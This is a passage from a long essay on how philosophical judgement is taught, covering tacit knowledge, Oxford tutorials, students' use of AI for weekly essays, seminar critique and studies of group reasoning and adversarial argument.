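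These conditions favoured accurate reports, because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose and every attribute was labelled. Someone judging an argument isn't given a list of the features that might make it weak. The instruction to pay attention may matter, though, because people may be able to notice some of what they fail to report if they try. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes testing this directly by training people to attend to their own thinking and seeing whether their reports then match their choices better.

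### Interviewing experts systematically

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding what experts omit when they explain their work. Analysts first study written procedures, case reports and videos to learn what to ask. They then choose a format for the finished account, such as a list of steps or a table of warning signs. Next they watch experts at work and interview several of them about what they are trying to achieve at each step, what they look for and what would make them change course. The analysts compare the answers and settle any differences with the experts. Finally, they turn the combined account into teaching material.

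Asking experts about particular occasions helps them describe their reasoning. Ericsson and Simon cited an older interview method in which pilots back from combat were asked to recall a time when they felt badly disoriented and say what they had seen, heard or felt just before. Pilots can answer that question from memory, whereas a general question like "How do you avoid disorientation?" encourages them to theorize.

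Such interviews can uncover knowledge that nobody has written down. Sixteen interviews with four surgeons who remove prostates with a robot produced detailed maps of the operation's goals, visual cues and common errors. The surgeons also described how they make up for being unable to feel the tissue, which the literature had not covered.

Training based on cognitive task analysis seems to work well. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, it had an average effect size of 0.87 compared with training whose content came from other sources. That is about the same as the effect of reciprocal teaching on researchers' own tests. There were relatively few studies, and the effect varied widely with the setting and the version of the method. Still, this is some of the best evidence for the sceptic's view that much tacit knowledge is merely unstated, since better descriptions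 of expertise did help people learn.

The studies came from various fields, but the method is typically used for practical tasks such as surgery, and none of the examples here is much like philosophy. The closest may be recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Militello (2026), who helped develop a version of the method for people without a background in cognitive psychology, describes using it to design training for that task. Recognising sepsis resembles philosophy in the same way as Polanyi's example of diagnosis, but in both cases clinicians get more definite feedback than philosophers do.

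An analyst could ask several philosophers to think aloud about the same unfamiliar paper, then ask them when they first became suspicious. This might yield a useful list of things to look for. Combining their accounts would be harder than combining surgeons' accounts, because philosophers often disagree about which premise is weak. If the analyst kept only what they all agreed on, the list might contain little more than the advice already in textbooks.

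### Learning a standard from examples

A tutor can say which of two objections is better even if she can't say how she recognises a good one. In *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989), Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on assessment, explained how students could learn from such judgments. He thought that to improve, students need to have roughly the same idea of good work as their teacher, compare their own work with it as they go, and know some ways to close the gap.

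Written criteria are not enough to show students what good work is. Many are vague, such as "well argued", and students learn what they mean only through experience. Teachers also use criteria that they don't think of until a piece of work violates one. Sadler proposed that students judge work of varying quality themselves, with guidance from someone who already knows the standard. A tutor might give a student six objections to Epicurus's argument about death and ask the student to rank them. The tutor then shows her own ranking, and they discuss the objection they disagree about most. The student can learn from the disagreement even if the tutor's explanation is incomplete. Some Oxford tutors never state their criteria, and their students may learn in the same way.

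Laboratory studies that Ericsson and Simon reviewed support part of this account. In experiments from 1932, people learned a concept from examples, and 20 to 25 per cent of successful learners' descriptions of it were defective, though those learners could almost always draw two correct examples. In another experiment, a boy learned to tell from pictures whether he was about to win on a wheel of fortune. He said he did not know how the winning and losing pictures differed, and gave a wrong answer when the experimenters pressed him.

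Ericsson and Simon warned that such learners might only have memorised examples, or picked up on a feature that happened to go with the right answer. Similarly, a philosophy student whose tutor's favourite essays all happen to be short and combative may learn to prefer short, combative essays. The tutor can guard against this by showing her a bad combative essay and a good patient one.

Tests in universities are promising but less direct. In *Improving Students' Learning by Developing their Understanding of Assessment Criteria and Processes* (2003), Chris Rust, Margaret Price and Berry O'Donovan described a workshop where business students marked sample assignments and discussed their marks with tutors. Those who took part later got better marks for their own work than those who did not. Attendance was voluntary, so keener students may explain some of the difference, and the students had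 written criteria as well as examples.

In *Peer Assessment without Assessment Criteria* (2014), Ian Jones and Lara Alcock had first-year mathematics students judge each other's answers on calculus without any criteria. The students used comparative judgement, in which they saw two answers at a time and said which was better, and a computer combined their choices into a ranking. This ranking agreed well with one by experts, so students can apply a standard that nobody has spelled out for them. The study did not test whether making the comparisons improved their judgement, and calculus has right answers on which students and experts can agree.

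In philosophy, a student who learns to predict her tutor's verdicts may be learning his prejudices along with his judgement. Comparing her own verdicts with those of several tutors would help her tell the two apart, unless the tutors share the same prejudices.

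## What happens in an Oxford tutorial, and what do students learn there?

Tutorials are a distinctive feature of undergraduate teaching at Oxford and Cambridge. In cognitive apprenticeship terms, they consist mostly of coaching and articulation. But the tutor usually sees only the finished essay, so has to ask questions to find out how the student arrived at it.

### From reading list to next week's essay

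Suppose a tutor sends a philosophy student a reading list and asks her whether death is bad for the person who dies. She reads for several days, decides what she thinks, and writes an essay defending her view. A science student is more likely to get a sheet of problems.

The student and tutor then meet for about an hour. She may have sent him the essay beforehand, or she may read it aloud while he interrupts. He usually begins by letting her ask about anything she didn't understand, then questions her about her essay. If she has argued that death is bad because it deprives people of future pleasures, he might ask whether not being born earlier also deprived her of pleasures. She has to decide on the spot whether to defend her claim, narrow it or give it up. At the end he sets the next essay.

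Will Moore, who taught at St John's College, described much the same routine in a 1968 book that Palfreyman (2001) quotes at length in *The Oxford Tutorial*. Moore stressed how much tutorials varied. The discussion could be a free exchange or "painfully one-sided information". He had sent bored pupils away after 50 minutes, but a philosophy tutorial that began at noon might go on until college lunch was over. The routine has changed little. According to the University of Oxford's *Personalised learning* page, applicants can expect one or two tutorials a week. Its page *Tutorials at Oxford* describes groups of one to three students and "a relaxed forum in which to try out new ideas".

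The most detailed figures come from a Commission of Inquiry that the university set up in the 1990s. It surveyed undergraduates about one term in 1996 and gave the results in *Chapter 9* of its 1997 report. Students had an average of 3.22 tutorials a fortnight and spent an average of 12.64 hours preparing for each, or about 20 hours a week. Preparation took 14 to 15 hours per tutorial in the humanities and social sciences, and about nine in the sciences, where students also had practical work. Most tutorials had one or two students, and few had four or more. Students had 48 per cent of their tutorials with their own tutor, who was responsible for their progress, and the rest with other people, so they could compare several tutors' judgements.

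### Where the system came from and what it costs

The modern tutorial system took shape in the nineteenth century. Palfreyman quotes a Royal Commission of 1922, which credited Benjamin Jowett of Balliol College with perfecting it. The system then spread through Oxford and on to Cambridge.

In 1966 another inquiry, the Franks Commission, said that tutorials should teach students to think for themselves. It worried that tutors were using them to pass on information, and recommended that students normally have no more than one a week. The university rejected this advice. The 1997 Commission also worried that tutors were using tutorials to prepare students for exams and to fill gaps left by their schools, and thought lectures and classes could do much of this instead.

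The system is expensive because it takes so much of the tutors' time, about twelve hours a week each when Palfreyman was writing. Palfreyman, the bursar of an Oxford college, estimated that Oxford spent at least £3,000 a year more on teaching each undergraduate than other British universities did. Most of the extra money went on tutorials and some on libraries. Soon afterwards, the Oxford Centre for Higher Education Policy Studies (OxCHEPS) put the full cost of an Oxford undergraduate's education at £18,600 a year, when British students paid £1,100 in fees. By 2025 the fee was £9,535, according to St Edmund Hall's *Financial Guide for Undergraduates 2025-entry*. The student newspaper Cherwell (2025) reported that the university still argues an undergraduate costs it far more than that.

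### Moore's case and Elton's objection

Moore thought that tutorials let students learn at their own pace and get an immediate response to their ideas. In Moore's view, the student and tutor should work on the same problem together and treat knowledge as open to dispute. Because students could find information for themselves, Moore saw the tutor's job as criticising what they made of it.

Moore knew that students soon learn which criteria and kinds of evidence their tutor favours. He expected good students to become independent later, and even to use the tutor's methods to reject the tutor's views. This would answer the worry that students merely absorb their tutors' prejudices, but Moore was relying on his own experience as a tutor.

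The philosopher J. R. Lucas, another Oxford tutor whom Palfreyman quotes, thought tutors often teach best in subjects they don't know. The student can then see how someone who starts out equally ignorant tackles an unfamiliar problem, much as Schoenfeld's students saw him do. Mash (2001), an economics tutor, disagreed about his own subject. He thought discussions often become sloppy when the tutor hasn't mastered the technical details. Both may be right, since a tutor can probably improvise more safely in subjects that rely less on established technique.

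Lewis Elton, who studied university teaching, called tutorials "firmly teacher centred" in 2001 and said that they may not normally lead to deep learning, except for the most able students. Researchers in this field say that students take a deep approach when they try to reach their own understanding of a subject, and a surface approach when they try to reproduce information.

Mash's account of good and bad tutorials suggests that Moore and Elton could each have been describing real ones. In a bad tutorial, the students have read little and written a hasty essay, so the irritated tutor explains the basics and does most of the talking. Mash compared this to giving a lecture as inefficiently as possible. In a good tutorial, the students already understand most of the basics. The tutor clears up the rest, and they can then discuss how the topic connects with others or where research on it should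 go next. On this account, a tutorial's success depends heavily on how students prepare for it.

### What students and tutors think tutorials are for

For *Variation in Students’ Experiences of the ‘Oxford Tutorial’* (2005), Paul Ashwin analysed interviews with 28 student volunteers at Oxford, from various subjects and all years. They described a typical week's work, and he sorted their accounts into four conceptions of what a tutorial is for. In *Variation in Academics’ Accounts of Tutorials* (2006), he did the same with 20 tutors, two from each of ten subjects. The table counts each person once, under the most advanced conception they expressed. The students' and tutors' conceptions are similar but don't match exactly.

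| Level | What students thought happened | Students | What tutors thought happened | Tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tutor explains what the student doesn't understand | 8 | Tutors help students understand concepts | 4 |
| 2 | The tutor shows the student how to see the subject as the tutor does | 10 | Students see how to approach the discipline | 4 |
| 3 | The tutor connects ideas to help the student reach a new perspective | 7 | Students discuss evidence critically | 7 |
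| 4 | Tutor and student exchange views and both reach a new understanding | 3 | Students develop and refine new positions | 5 |

At the first level, a history student liked tutorials that resembled lectures because they provided well-organised notes. At the second, a biochemistry student described a tutor asking leading questions until the student reached the conclusion the tutor wanted. At the third, a psychology student had been terrified by a tutor who found misunderstandings the student had not noticed and kept asking questions until the student saw them. At the fourth, another history student remembered a professor on his hands and knees among maps and books, trying to work out something that neither of them knew.

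Ashwin concluded that Elton's description fitted some students' experience and Moore's fitted others'. Eighteen of the 28 students were at the first two levels, which are closer to Elton's view. Cosgrove (2011) later reported in *Critical thinking in the Oxford tutorial* that these 18 took a surface approach to learning. But Ashwin had sorted the students by what they thought tutorials were for and had not measured how they studied.

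The second level may also be better than its place in the table suggests. Ashwin ranked it low because these students thought there was one correct way to see a topic. But if a tutor can't fully explain his judgement, much of what a student needs is to learn to see problems as he does. A physics student at this level watched the tutor work through problems on the board and picked up new ways of approaching them. One life sciences tutor let students choose the questions so that they could watch the tutor answer without preparation. Both are examples of modelling. Students do eventually have to question the tutor's view, but they may need to understand it first.

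The tutors' descriptions varied even within subjects. In six of the ten subjects, the two tutors were at different levels, and experienced tutors were no more likely than others to be at the higher ones. The demands of a course also seemed to matter. One social sciences tutor used tutorials on one course to help students develop their own ideas, but on another course, which had a lot to cover before the exam, had five points that students needed to take away.

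In the humanities and social sciences, seven of the eight tutors were at the top two levels, but only seven of the 14 students were. Perhaps some tutors think they are holding a discussion while their students think they are being told the answer. The samples are too small to establish this. Ashwin also chose the tutors for variety and did not interview their own students.

### Do students who see tutorials as discussions learn more?

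Ashwin and his colleague Keith Trigwell also used questionnaires, and gave an early version to 387 students in four departments who had just taken their final exams. Times Higher Education reported that these students considered feedback in weekly tutorials vital to understanding their subjects. Many also suspected that, despite the talk of exploring knowledge, the purpose was to get them through their exams.

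In a later survey of 155 students at one college, those at the third and fourth levels were more likely to take a deep approach to learning, find their surroundings supportive and expect good results. In the largest survey, which covered 2,330 Oxford undergraduates, students who took a deep approach did better in exams than those who took a surface approach, according to Cosgrove. They also rated the teaching more highly and felt more confident and motivated.

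These results fit the idea that students gain more from tutorials when they treat them as discussions. But a student who already reasons well gives the tutor more to discuss, and may come to see tutorials as discussions for that reason. The exam results are the only measure here that does not rely on students' own reports, and exams reward knowledge and quick writing as well as reasoning.

### What tutors say aloud and what they leave out

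Cosgrove also did his own study. He interviewed three politics tutors and seven of their second-year students, nearly all of whom were studying philosophy, politics and economics. He was the only one of these researchers to sit in on tutorials, and he watched four.

The tutors and students all said that an essay should start by clarifying the question, defining its key terms and identifying its assumptions. Every tutorial Cosgrove watched began with these terms and assumptions. The students seemed to have learned this. One admitted that they had not explained the question in earlier essays and had started to after tutors complained. Another said that defining the terms now sometimes took up almost half an essay.

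The students found it much harder to say how they judged an argument. Only one gave a clear answer, which came from formal logic. Others relied on instinct or on what sounded right, and one found it almost impossible to criticise another student's essay. One tutor had definite criteria, such as whether an essay was coherent and whether the evidence supported it, but he had never told his students about them. During the interview, he decided that he probably should. Another tutor thought that students learned to present a structured argument as a by-product of tutorials, and that tutorials were not necessarily the place to teach it explicitly.

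Cosgrove hypothesizes that students tend to acquire the skills that several tutors explain and insist on, but not those that tutors leave implicit. If he is right, people don't become good judges of arguments just by working with one.

Cosgrove took clear, detailed answers as evidence of understanding and vague ones as evidence of its absence. But a student who judged arguments well by instinct might, like the boy with the wheel of fortune, have been unable to say how, and would then have given much the same answer as a student who judged them badly. To tell the two apart, Cosgrove would have had to ask them to assess some arguments. Defining terms is also easier to describe than weighing an argument, and probably easier to learn, whatever tutors say about it.

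Some of the evidence does not depend on how well students describe their own thinking. In the tutorials, students often began by saying they agreed or disagreed with an author, and seemed to have trouble explaining why when the tutor asked. The tutor who had kept his criteria to himself also said his students judged arguments mainly by whether they agreed with them. Many students who sent comments to the 1997 Commission complained that their tutors gave too little feedback to help them identify their weaknesses. The Commission thought these students had mostly misunderstood tutorials, which it said should centre on discussion and not on marks, but it agreed that they were entitled to helpful written comments.

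A tutor can state criteria in a few minutes. Knowing them would not be enough for a student to judge whether a particular argument was coherent, but she would at least know to consider the question.

### Bluffing, attacking and keeping quiet

Tutorials can reward those who talk well, because students have to answer on the spot. One student told Cosgrove about a partner in ethics tutorials who did no reading but could keep talking until the tutor stopped him. Another said that such students got better at bluffing because tutors did not discourage it. This second student had sat through most tutorials in one subject without speaking while the others talked back and forth.

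A politics tutor in the study complained that Oxford taught philosophy in an "almost entirely destructive" way, training students to choose whichever reading of Kant made him look incoherent. He was criticising colleagues in another subject, and Cosgrove did not interview any philosophy tutors. But a student who only attacks arguments cannot know whether a premise is really weak. She also has to ask how its author could repair it, as the tutor did with Epicurus's argument.

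Other students are too anxious to learn much. One student in Cosgrove's study had three days to read 200 pages on an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, and was then so nervous about the result that it was hard to take anything in. For *Investigating Gender Bias in Oxford MChem Chemistry Tutorials*, Bruce interviewed chemistry students to find out why more men than women at Oxford get first-class degrees in the subject. Women described having to push themselves to speak, and feeling anxious, frustrated and lonely. Bruce suggested that this leaves them less attention for the chemistry, though the interviews can't show whether it affects their results. The interviews do suggest that not all students find tutorials the "relaxed forum" the university describes.

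### Is it the tutorial or the preparation?

None of these studies compares tutorials with another way of teaching the same students. Ashwin and Cosgrove recorded what students and tutors thought, and the surveys compared Oxford students with one another. The success of Oxford's graduates does not show that tutorials teach better either, since Oxford's selection of able applicants could explain much of it. Outside assessors have praised the tutorials as demanding and intellectually vigorous, but they did not test whether students would have learned less from classes.

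Even if Oxford students learn to reason better than they would elsewhere, the conversation with the tutor may not be the main cause. In 1996, students spent nearly 13 hours preparing for each tutorial. A physicist told Ashwin that the preparation was "the important thing", and that the tutorial showed whether you had done it right. Mash pointed out that a student in such a small group can't hide being unprepared, which is a strong reason to prepare. So tutorials may work largely by making students read and write every week, and a university could probably arrange that for less money.

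Defenders of the tutorial would reply that writing the essay is only part of the exercise. Marjorie Reeves, an Oxford tutor whom Moore quoted, said the tutorial's purpose was to help a student examine her own work critically and then reconstruct it. In Reeves's view, an essay without detailed, individual criticism left the student's education unfinished. This is plausible, since a student who doesn't notice a fault may repeat it from essay to essay until it becomes a habit. But written comments might also reveal the fault, and nobody has tested how much the conversation adds.

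### Essays written with AI

Students can now hand over much of the preparation to AI. In 1968, Moore mentioned pupils who brought essays that were not their own, but such essays are now far easier to get. The Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) covered 1,054 full-time undergraduates across the United Kingdom and found that almost all used AI. In September 2025, Oxford began offering all staff and students ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for universities, according to the university's page on *AI and academic practice*.

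Oxford's policy on *AI use in summative assessment* covers only work that counts towards a degree. Weekly essays do not, so students have to follow their college's rules and their tutor's advice when writing them. Jesus College, Oxford's *Undergraduate Code of Conduct for Use of AI*, approved in October 2025, bans students from using AI to produce any part of a tutorial essay, essay plan or problem sheet without the tutor's permission. It also bans AI proofreading. A tutor who suspects a breach investigates it first.

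Tutors differ in how much they let students use AI. In Cherwell's *‘Curly quotation marks’ and ‘Americanisms’* (2026), a student described staying behind after a tutorial to ask about something that interested her. Her tutor instead asked whether she had used AI for her notes and plan, and she "lost all confidence". She found younger tutors more willing to let her use AI to understand difficult ideas.

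Nobody knows how many tutorial essays AI writes. Cherwell found that the university had handled 33 suspected cases of AI misconduct between July 2023 and January 2026, 28 of them in 2025. But those figures cover only officially assessed work.

Tutorials offer some protection against cheating with AI. A student who can't explain her essay may be found out within minutes, although the bluffers in Cosgrove's study suggest some would get away with it. Students also have less to gain by cheating. As a student argued in Cherwell's *Don’t let the chatbots win* (2025), the worst a bad weekly essay can lead to is a rough tutorial. But the fear of embarrassment that makes some students prepare could tempt others to bring an essay written by AI.

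One case shows what a student might lose. In Cherwell's *‘We need a different approach’* (2025), a student of computer science and philosophy described choosing an argument for an essay and then finding that it made no sense. The student gave the draft to an AI system and asked it to continue. The AI wrote something much better than the student could have written. The student marked the AI's sections in red, and the tutor did not mind.

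Because the student was open about using AI, the two of them could still discuss the argument. But the student had turned to AI at the point where the argument stopped making sense, and working out why would have been good practice in judging arguments. A social sciences tutor interviewed for the same article thought the main problem with such essays was that students missed a chance to learn, rather than that the essays deceived tutors. A humanities professor worried that Oxford could avoid the question by letting students use AI as they liked and relying on in-person exams. Those exams might reveal that a student had not learned to construct an argument, but only after most of her tutorials were over.

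## How does seminar critique train judgement?

In a philosophy seminar, a student presents an argument to people who have read different things and distrust different steps, and she has to answer all of them. In a tutorial she has to satisfy only one critic, and if her tutor shares one of her blind spots, she may not find out about it for years. The others in the seminar also see experienced philosophers disagree about whether an objection works, which rarely happens in tutorials.

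Research talks follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Timothy Williamson describes the conventions in *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?*, an article for the Institute of Art and Ideas. A serious conference may set aside an hour for questions after each talk, and a questioner can go back and forth with the speaker several times. Audience members raise a hand to ask a new question or a finger to follow up on the current one. They watch the exchange as if it were a chess match, but the chair doesn't decide who won, and people may leave with different opinions about who did.

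### One claim, three objectors

Suppose a graduate student presents a paper in which she defines lying as saying something you believe is false in order to deceive your listener. She wants to use this definition to show that lying is wrong because deception is wrong.

One listener describes a student who was filmed cheating but tells the dean he didn't do it. The student knows the dean has seen the film and won't believe him, but he also knows the dean never punishes anyone without a confession. He seems to be lying, yet he isn't trying to deceive the dean. The presenter replies that he may be trying to deceive whoever reads the record of the meeting. The listener asks her to suppose that nobody keeps a record. She concedes and drops the intent to deceive from her definition, so that lying is just saying something you believe is false.

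A second listener points out that actors would then be lying whenever they played a part. The presenter revises the definition again, so that lying means saying something you believe is false while giving your word that it is true. This covers the cheating student but not the actor.

A third listener asks whether the paper's main argument still holds. If people can lie without trying to deceive anyone, deception can't be what makes every lie wrong. This is a more serious problem for the paper than either counterexample, and neither of the other objectors had mentioned it.

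Goldstein, Crowell and Kuhn describe the psychologist Selma Leitão's theory that the most successful arguments go from a claim to a counter-claim, and then to a reply that incorporates both. The presenter's appeal to the record only defended her claim. Her final definition is closer to the kind of reply Leitão describes, because it keeps the idea that a liar misuses the hearer's trust but drops the part that the cheating student refuted.

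The presenter learns that her argument depended on a phrase she had hardly examined, and that her first attempt to fix it was too hasty. The first objector learns that his example had a gap, which he noticed only when she used it to get around his objection.

A silent listener could also learn a good deal, especially if she wrote down her own objection before the discussion began. She could then compare it with the other three, much as Sadler wanted students to compare their verdicts with a teacher's. If she heard one professor say that the cheating student isn't really lying and another insist that he is, she would learn that the verdict is in dispute, which she could not have learned from either professor alone. Williamson thinks a public argument between two senior philosophers is worthwhile even if neither will ever persuade the other, as long as uncommitted graduate students are there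 to make up their own minds. But nobody tells those students whether they have judged correctly, and some may simply side with the more confident speaker.

The objectors are probably less independent than they look, because once someone has described the cheating student, others will want to discuss him. If everyone wrote down an objection before anyone spoke, the presenter would hear a wider range of objections.

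### The design studio

None of the three objectors told the presenter how to write a better paper. In the architecture school tradition of critique, by contrast, the teacher tries to improve the work. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, made this tradition famous in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983).

Schön analysed a session between a student he called Petra and her studio master, Quist. Petra was designing a school and could not make the building fit its sloping site. Quist laid tracing paper over her drawings and talked as he sketched. He told her to impose some geometry on the site, even an arbitrary one, because she could break it later. He then drew classrooms stepping down the slope and looked at the result. The changes of level created small nooks for children, and a gallery that Petra had treated as minor became important to the whole design. Schön called this reflection-in-action,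 which means noticing the unplanned results of a move and using them to guide the next one.

In cognitive apprenticeship terms, Quist was coaching and modelling at once. Petra had already struggled with the problem, so she could see how he handled the point where she had got stuck. A philosopher could do something similar by taking the presenter's definition of lying and trying to repair it aloud, showing the failed attempts too. This seems to be rare. In *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, the philosopher Joseph Heath says that economists sometimes suggest a better way to build a model but that philosophers "never have any positive suggestions".

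A student taught by Quist's method may end up with her teacher's design and no idea how to produce another. In a later book, Schön described a studio master and a student who each defended their own view of her project and never found out what the other meant. His evidence consists of close readings of particular sessions, which show how a master thinks but not whether Petra designed her next building better.

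### Does talking it over improve reasoning?

Experiments on discussion mostly use questions with known answers. *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions* (Smith et al., 2009) reports a study of 350 students in a genetics course at the University of Colorado, who answered multiple-choice questions with handheld clickers. Students answered each question alone, discussed it with their neighbours, and answered it again. More of them were usually right the second time, but they might just have copied a neighbour who seemed to know. So each student then worked alone on a new question that tested the same concept in a different form.

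On average, 52 per cent of students were right at first, 68 per cent after the discussion, and 73 per cent on the new question. Of those who got the original question wrong both times, 44 per cent got the new one right. Smith and colleagues concluded that discussion improves understanding even when nobody in the group knows the answer at first. But students also had extra time to think, and the study had no comparison group that spent this time thinking alone.

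In a follow-up study, *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning*, Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011) found that students learned substantially more from a discussion followed by the instructor's explanation than from either alone. The explanation alone did not help the strongest students.

Psychologists have also studied groups with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Suppose four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side? Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

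Groups do much better than individuals on this task. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reviews three studies that compared them. In one, 9 per cent of people working alone found the answer, compared with 70 per cent in groups. The figures were 9 and 50 per cent in another study, and 20 and 63 per cent in the third.

A group could do better simply because one member knows the answer and persuades the rest. Researchers can check how often this happens using *DeliData* (2021), a collection of 500 recorded discussions of the task by groups of two to five people. After talking, 64 per cent of the groups did better than their members had done alone. According to *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), in 44 per cent of the groups where at least one person finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it. Some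 of these groups may have reasoned their way to it together. Others may have found it by elimination, since four cards allow only a few plausible choices once someone questions the obvious one.

Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentinian undergraduates a task closer to what happens in a seminar. Students judged whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. Half worked alone, and the others had to agree on answers in groups of three to five. Groups correctly judged 81 per cent of the valid arguments, and individuals 68 per cent. But groups did worse on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, correctly rejecting an average of 0.99 of them, compared with 1.22 for individuals. One of these arguments was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women.

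The difference is small, and it is less certain than it looks because the analysis counted each group member separately, even though everyone in a group had given the same answer. In a second study, groups were no better than individuals at judging invalid arguments, but again did better on valid ones. Still, the result suggests a weakness that seminars could share. If everyone already believes the conclusion, they may have no reason to look for the gap in the argument.

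### Three years of arguing in pairs

The best evidence about questions without agreed answers comes from children. Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell ran a three-year programme at an American middle school, with pupils who were 11 or 12 when it began. Two of three similar classes, chosen at random, spent two lessons a week arguing about social questions such as whether parents should be allowed to teach their children at home.

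The pupils spent about seven weeks on each topic. They first met with others on their side to collect reasons and predict what their opponents would say. Then each pupil and a partner argued by online chat against six opposing pairs in turn. While they waited for replies, they reread the exchange and considered how to improve their arguments. The two sides then held a debate. Afterwards, adults took the pupils through a diagram of the arguments, with points for good moves, and each pupil wrote an essay. The third class discussed similar questions with a teacher and wrote about 14 essays a year, compared with four in the arguing classes.

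At the start, 35 per cent of pupils in both groups criticised the opposing position when they wrote about teachers' pay. Three years later, 79 per cent of the arguing pupils did so, compared with 29 per cent of the others. On euthanasia, a topic that neither group had practised for the test, the figures were 73 and 29 per cent. So pupils learned more about answering an opponent by arguing with one than by writing over three times as many essays. The clearest gains appeared only in the second year.

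The researchers assigned only three classes, so differences between the classes or their teachers could explain part of the result. The programme also combined many activities, and the study does not show which ones mattered. The study's main weakness as evidence about training judgement is that coders counted the kinds of argument in an essay but did not grade their quality. One pupil, for example, got credit for arguing that if everybody chose euthanasia, medicine would make no progress. Far fewer pupils learned to admit a weakness in their own position or a strength in their opponents'. On euthanasia, 30 per cent of the arguing pupils did this, against 18 per cent of the others.

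Later studies tested what an expert opponent adds. Papathomas's *Expert Modeling in Argumentive Discourse* describes a year-long study with random assignment in which pupils argued online against pairs of other pupils. For some pupils, an educated adult secretly replaced the opposing pair in half of the arguments. The adults concentrated on more advanced kinds of objection, and these pupils soon used them more than pupils who argued only with each other. The difference grew over the year and persisted on a new topic.

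Halpern (2022), in *Youth Apprenticeship in Reasoned Discourse*, tried a shorter version with 64 pupils over four weeks. Adults often asked some of the pupils "How do we know?" and whether a conclusion followed. In a final argument on a new topic, these pupils objected to an opponent's reasoning, rather than their facts, an average of 3.48 times, compared with 1.38 for the other pupils. The first group also talked more, so the gap is smaller as a share of everything they said, at about 18 per cent against 12. Little of the improvement carried over to their essays. These pupils may have picked up a useful habit of asking whether a conclusion follows, but neither study shows that pupils became better at judging whether it does.

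Psychologists distinguish tasks like Wason's, where someone with the right answer can demonstrate it, from matters of judgement, where nobody can. Being able to demonstrate the answer probably explains much of the groups' success with the cards. One member can point out that an odd number behind the E would break the rule, and the others can see that this is true. In the seminar on lying, nobody could demonstrate in the same way that the cheating student lied. A group discussing such a question may come to agree without getting closer to the truth.

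### What Moulton objected to

Philosophers also disagree about whether attacking arguments is a good way to teach people to judge them. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, first published in 1983, Janice Moulton (2003) criticised what she called the Adversary Method. Philosophers who use it assume that the best way to evaluate a claim is to expose it to the most extreme opposition. Moulton accepted that this is sometimes useful but objected to treating it as the only way to evaluate philosophy.

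Moulton's main example was Judith Thomson's defence of abortion. Thomson grants her opponents that a fetus is a person, and asks you to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. If you may disconnect yourself, the fact that a fetus is a person isn't enough to show that abortion is wrong. Moulton thought this argument was excellent against an opponent, but it left out much of what a woman deciding about an abortion has to consider, such as her duties to other people and the life the child would have. Someone making up her mind has to weigh all the important features of a problem together, and a counterexample can't help her do that because it has to isolate a few of them.

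Moulton also thought the method let vague theories escape refutation. An objector can refute a precise claim with one example, but someone defending a vague one can promise to deal with the example later. And people who lose an argument in public often blame their own performance and keep their beliefs. On Moulton's reading, Socrates instead looked for premises the other person accepted, because he wanted to change that person's mind rather than win in front of an audience.

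Moulton suggested asking other questions about an argument, such as which plausible premises would make it a good one, why it matters, and how it fits with other beliefs. The third listener in the seminar on lying asked a question of this sort, which proved the most useful. A student who learns only to produce counterexamples might never think to ask it.

Moulton also complained that people confuse aggression with competence. This puts women at a disadvantage, because people notice aggression more readily in women than in men and dislike it more. Phyllis Rooney later argued in *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason* (2010) that philosophy has its own adversarial style, and that feminists can criticise it without making controversial claims about how men and women differ.

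It is harder to establish whether this style drives people out of philosophy. Heath doubts it, since law is also adversarial and attracts many women. A reader who had moved from philosophy to education sent him a list of studies on gender, confidence and class participation, but had found none about philosophy classes. The women who told Bruce how hard they found it to speak in Oxford tutorials were studying chemistry, so an adversarial tradition in philosophy can't be the whole explanation. The style may still do harm, and researchers who study seminars would miss anyone it had already driven out.

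### The case for hard questions

Heath's defence starts from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Scientists restrain it with controlled experiments and statistics. Heath, who is married to a surgeon, noticed that surgeons ask each other gentle questions after research talks, then say in the corridor how bad the study was. They told him this did not matter because journal referees would catch the mistakes. Philosophers have fewer such safeguards, so they depend more on colleagues who enjoy finding faults.

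Heath gives an example from a talk by a distinguished colleague, who argued that the rights in Canada's constitution are really about producing good consequences, although they read like absolute duties. Heath asked how someone would have to word a right to rule out that interpretation. The speaker had no answer and admitted afterwards that he had never thought about it. The question was adversarial but not rude, a distinction Heath insists on. It also showed everyone in the room a test they could apply to their own theories.

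Williamson adds that hard questions protect people with little power. If audiences avoid them, prestigious speakers can bluff and get away with bad arguments. Some Oxford students said the same of their tutorial partners. Williamson remembers a scholar who told a student society that taking Nietzsche's philosophy seriously makes a person's life radically unconventional. An undergraduate asked why, in that case, he was a professor giving a conventional lecture. The scholar said he did not see the relevance, but everyone else did.

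Williamson describes philosophical discussion as a kind of gladiatorial combat, though he concedes that bluster can silence careful reasoning and that confident people are not especially likely to be right. Graham Priest (2019), in a review of Williamson's *Doing Philosophy*, replied that this is how people do philosophy in certain places and at certain times. Priest agreed that philosophers make progress by criticising each other, but said they can do it cooperatively. The two sides are fairly close here, because Priest and Moulton mostly oppose the combative style rather than the practice of raising objections, which Heath and Williamson defend.

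### Rules for criticising people

Several philosophers have proposed rules that would keep the objections and reduce the hostility. Daniel Dennett, who credited his rules to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, advised critics to restate a view so well that its author wishes she had put it that way, then list points of agreement and say what they have learned from her before criticising it. David Chalmers has published guidelines for discussions in which he asks people not to dominate or keep pressing one objection until the speaker gives in.

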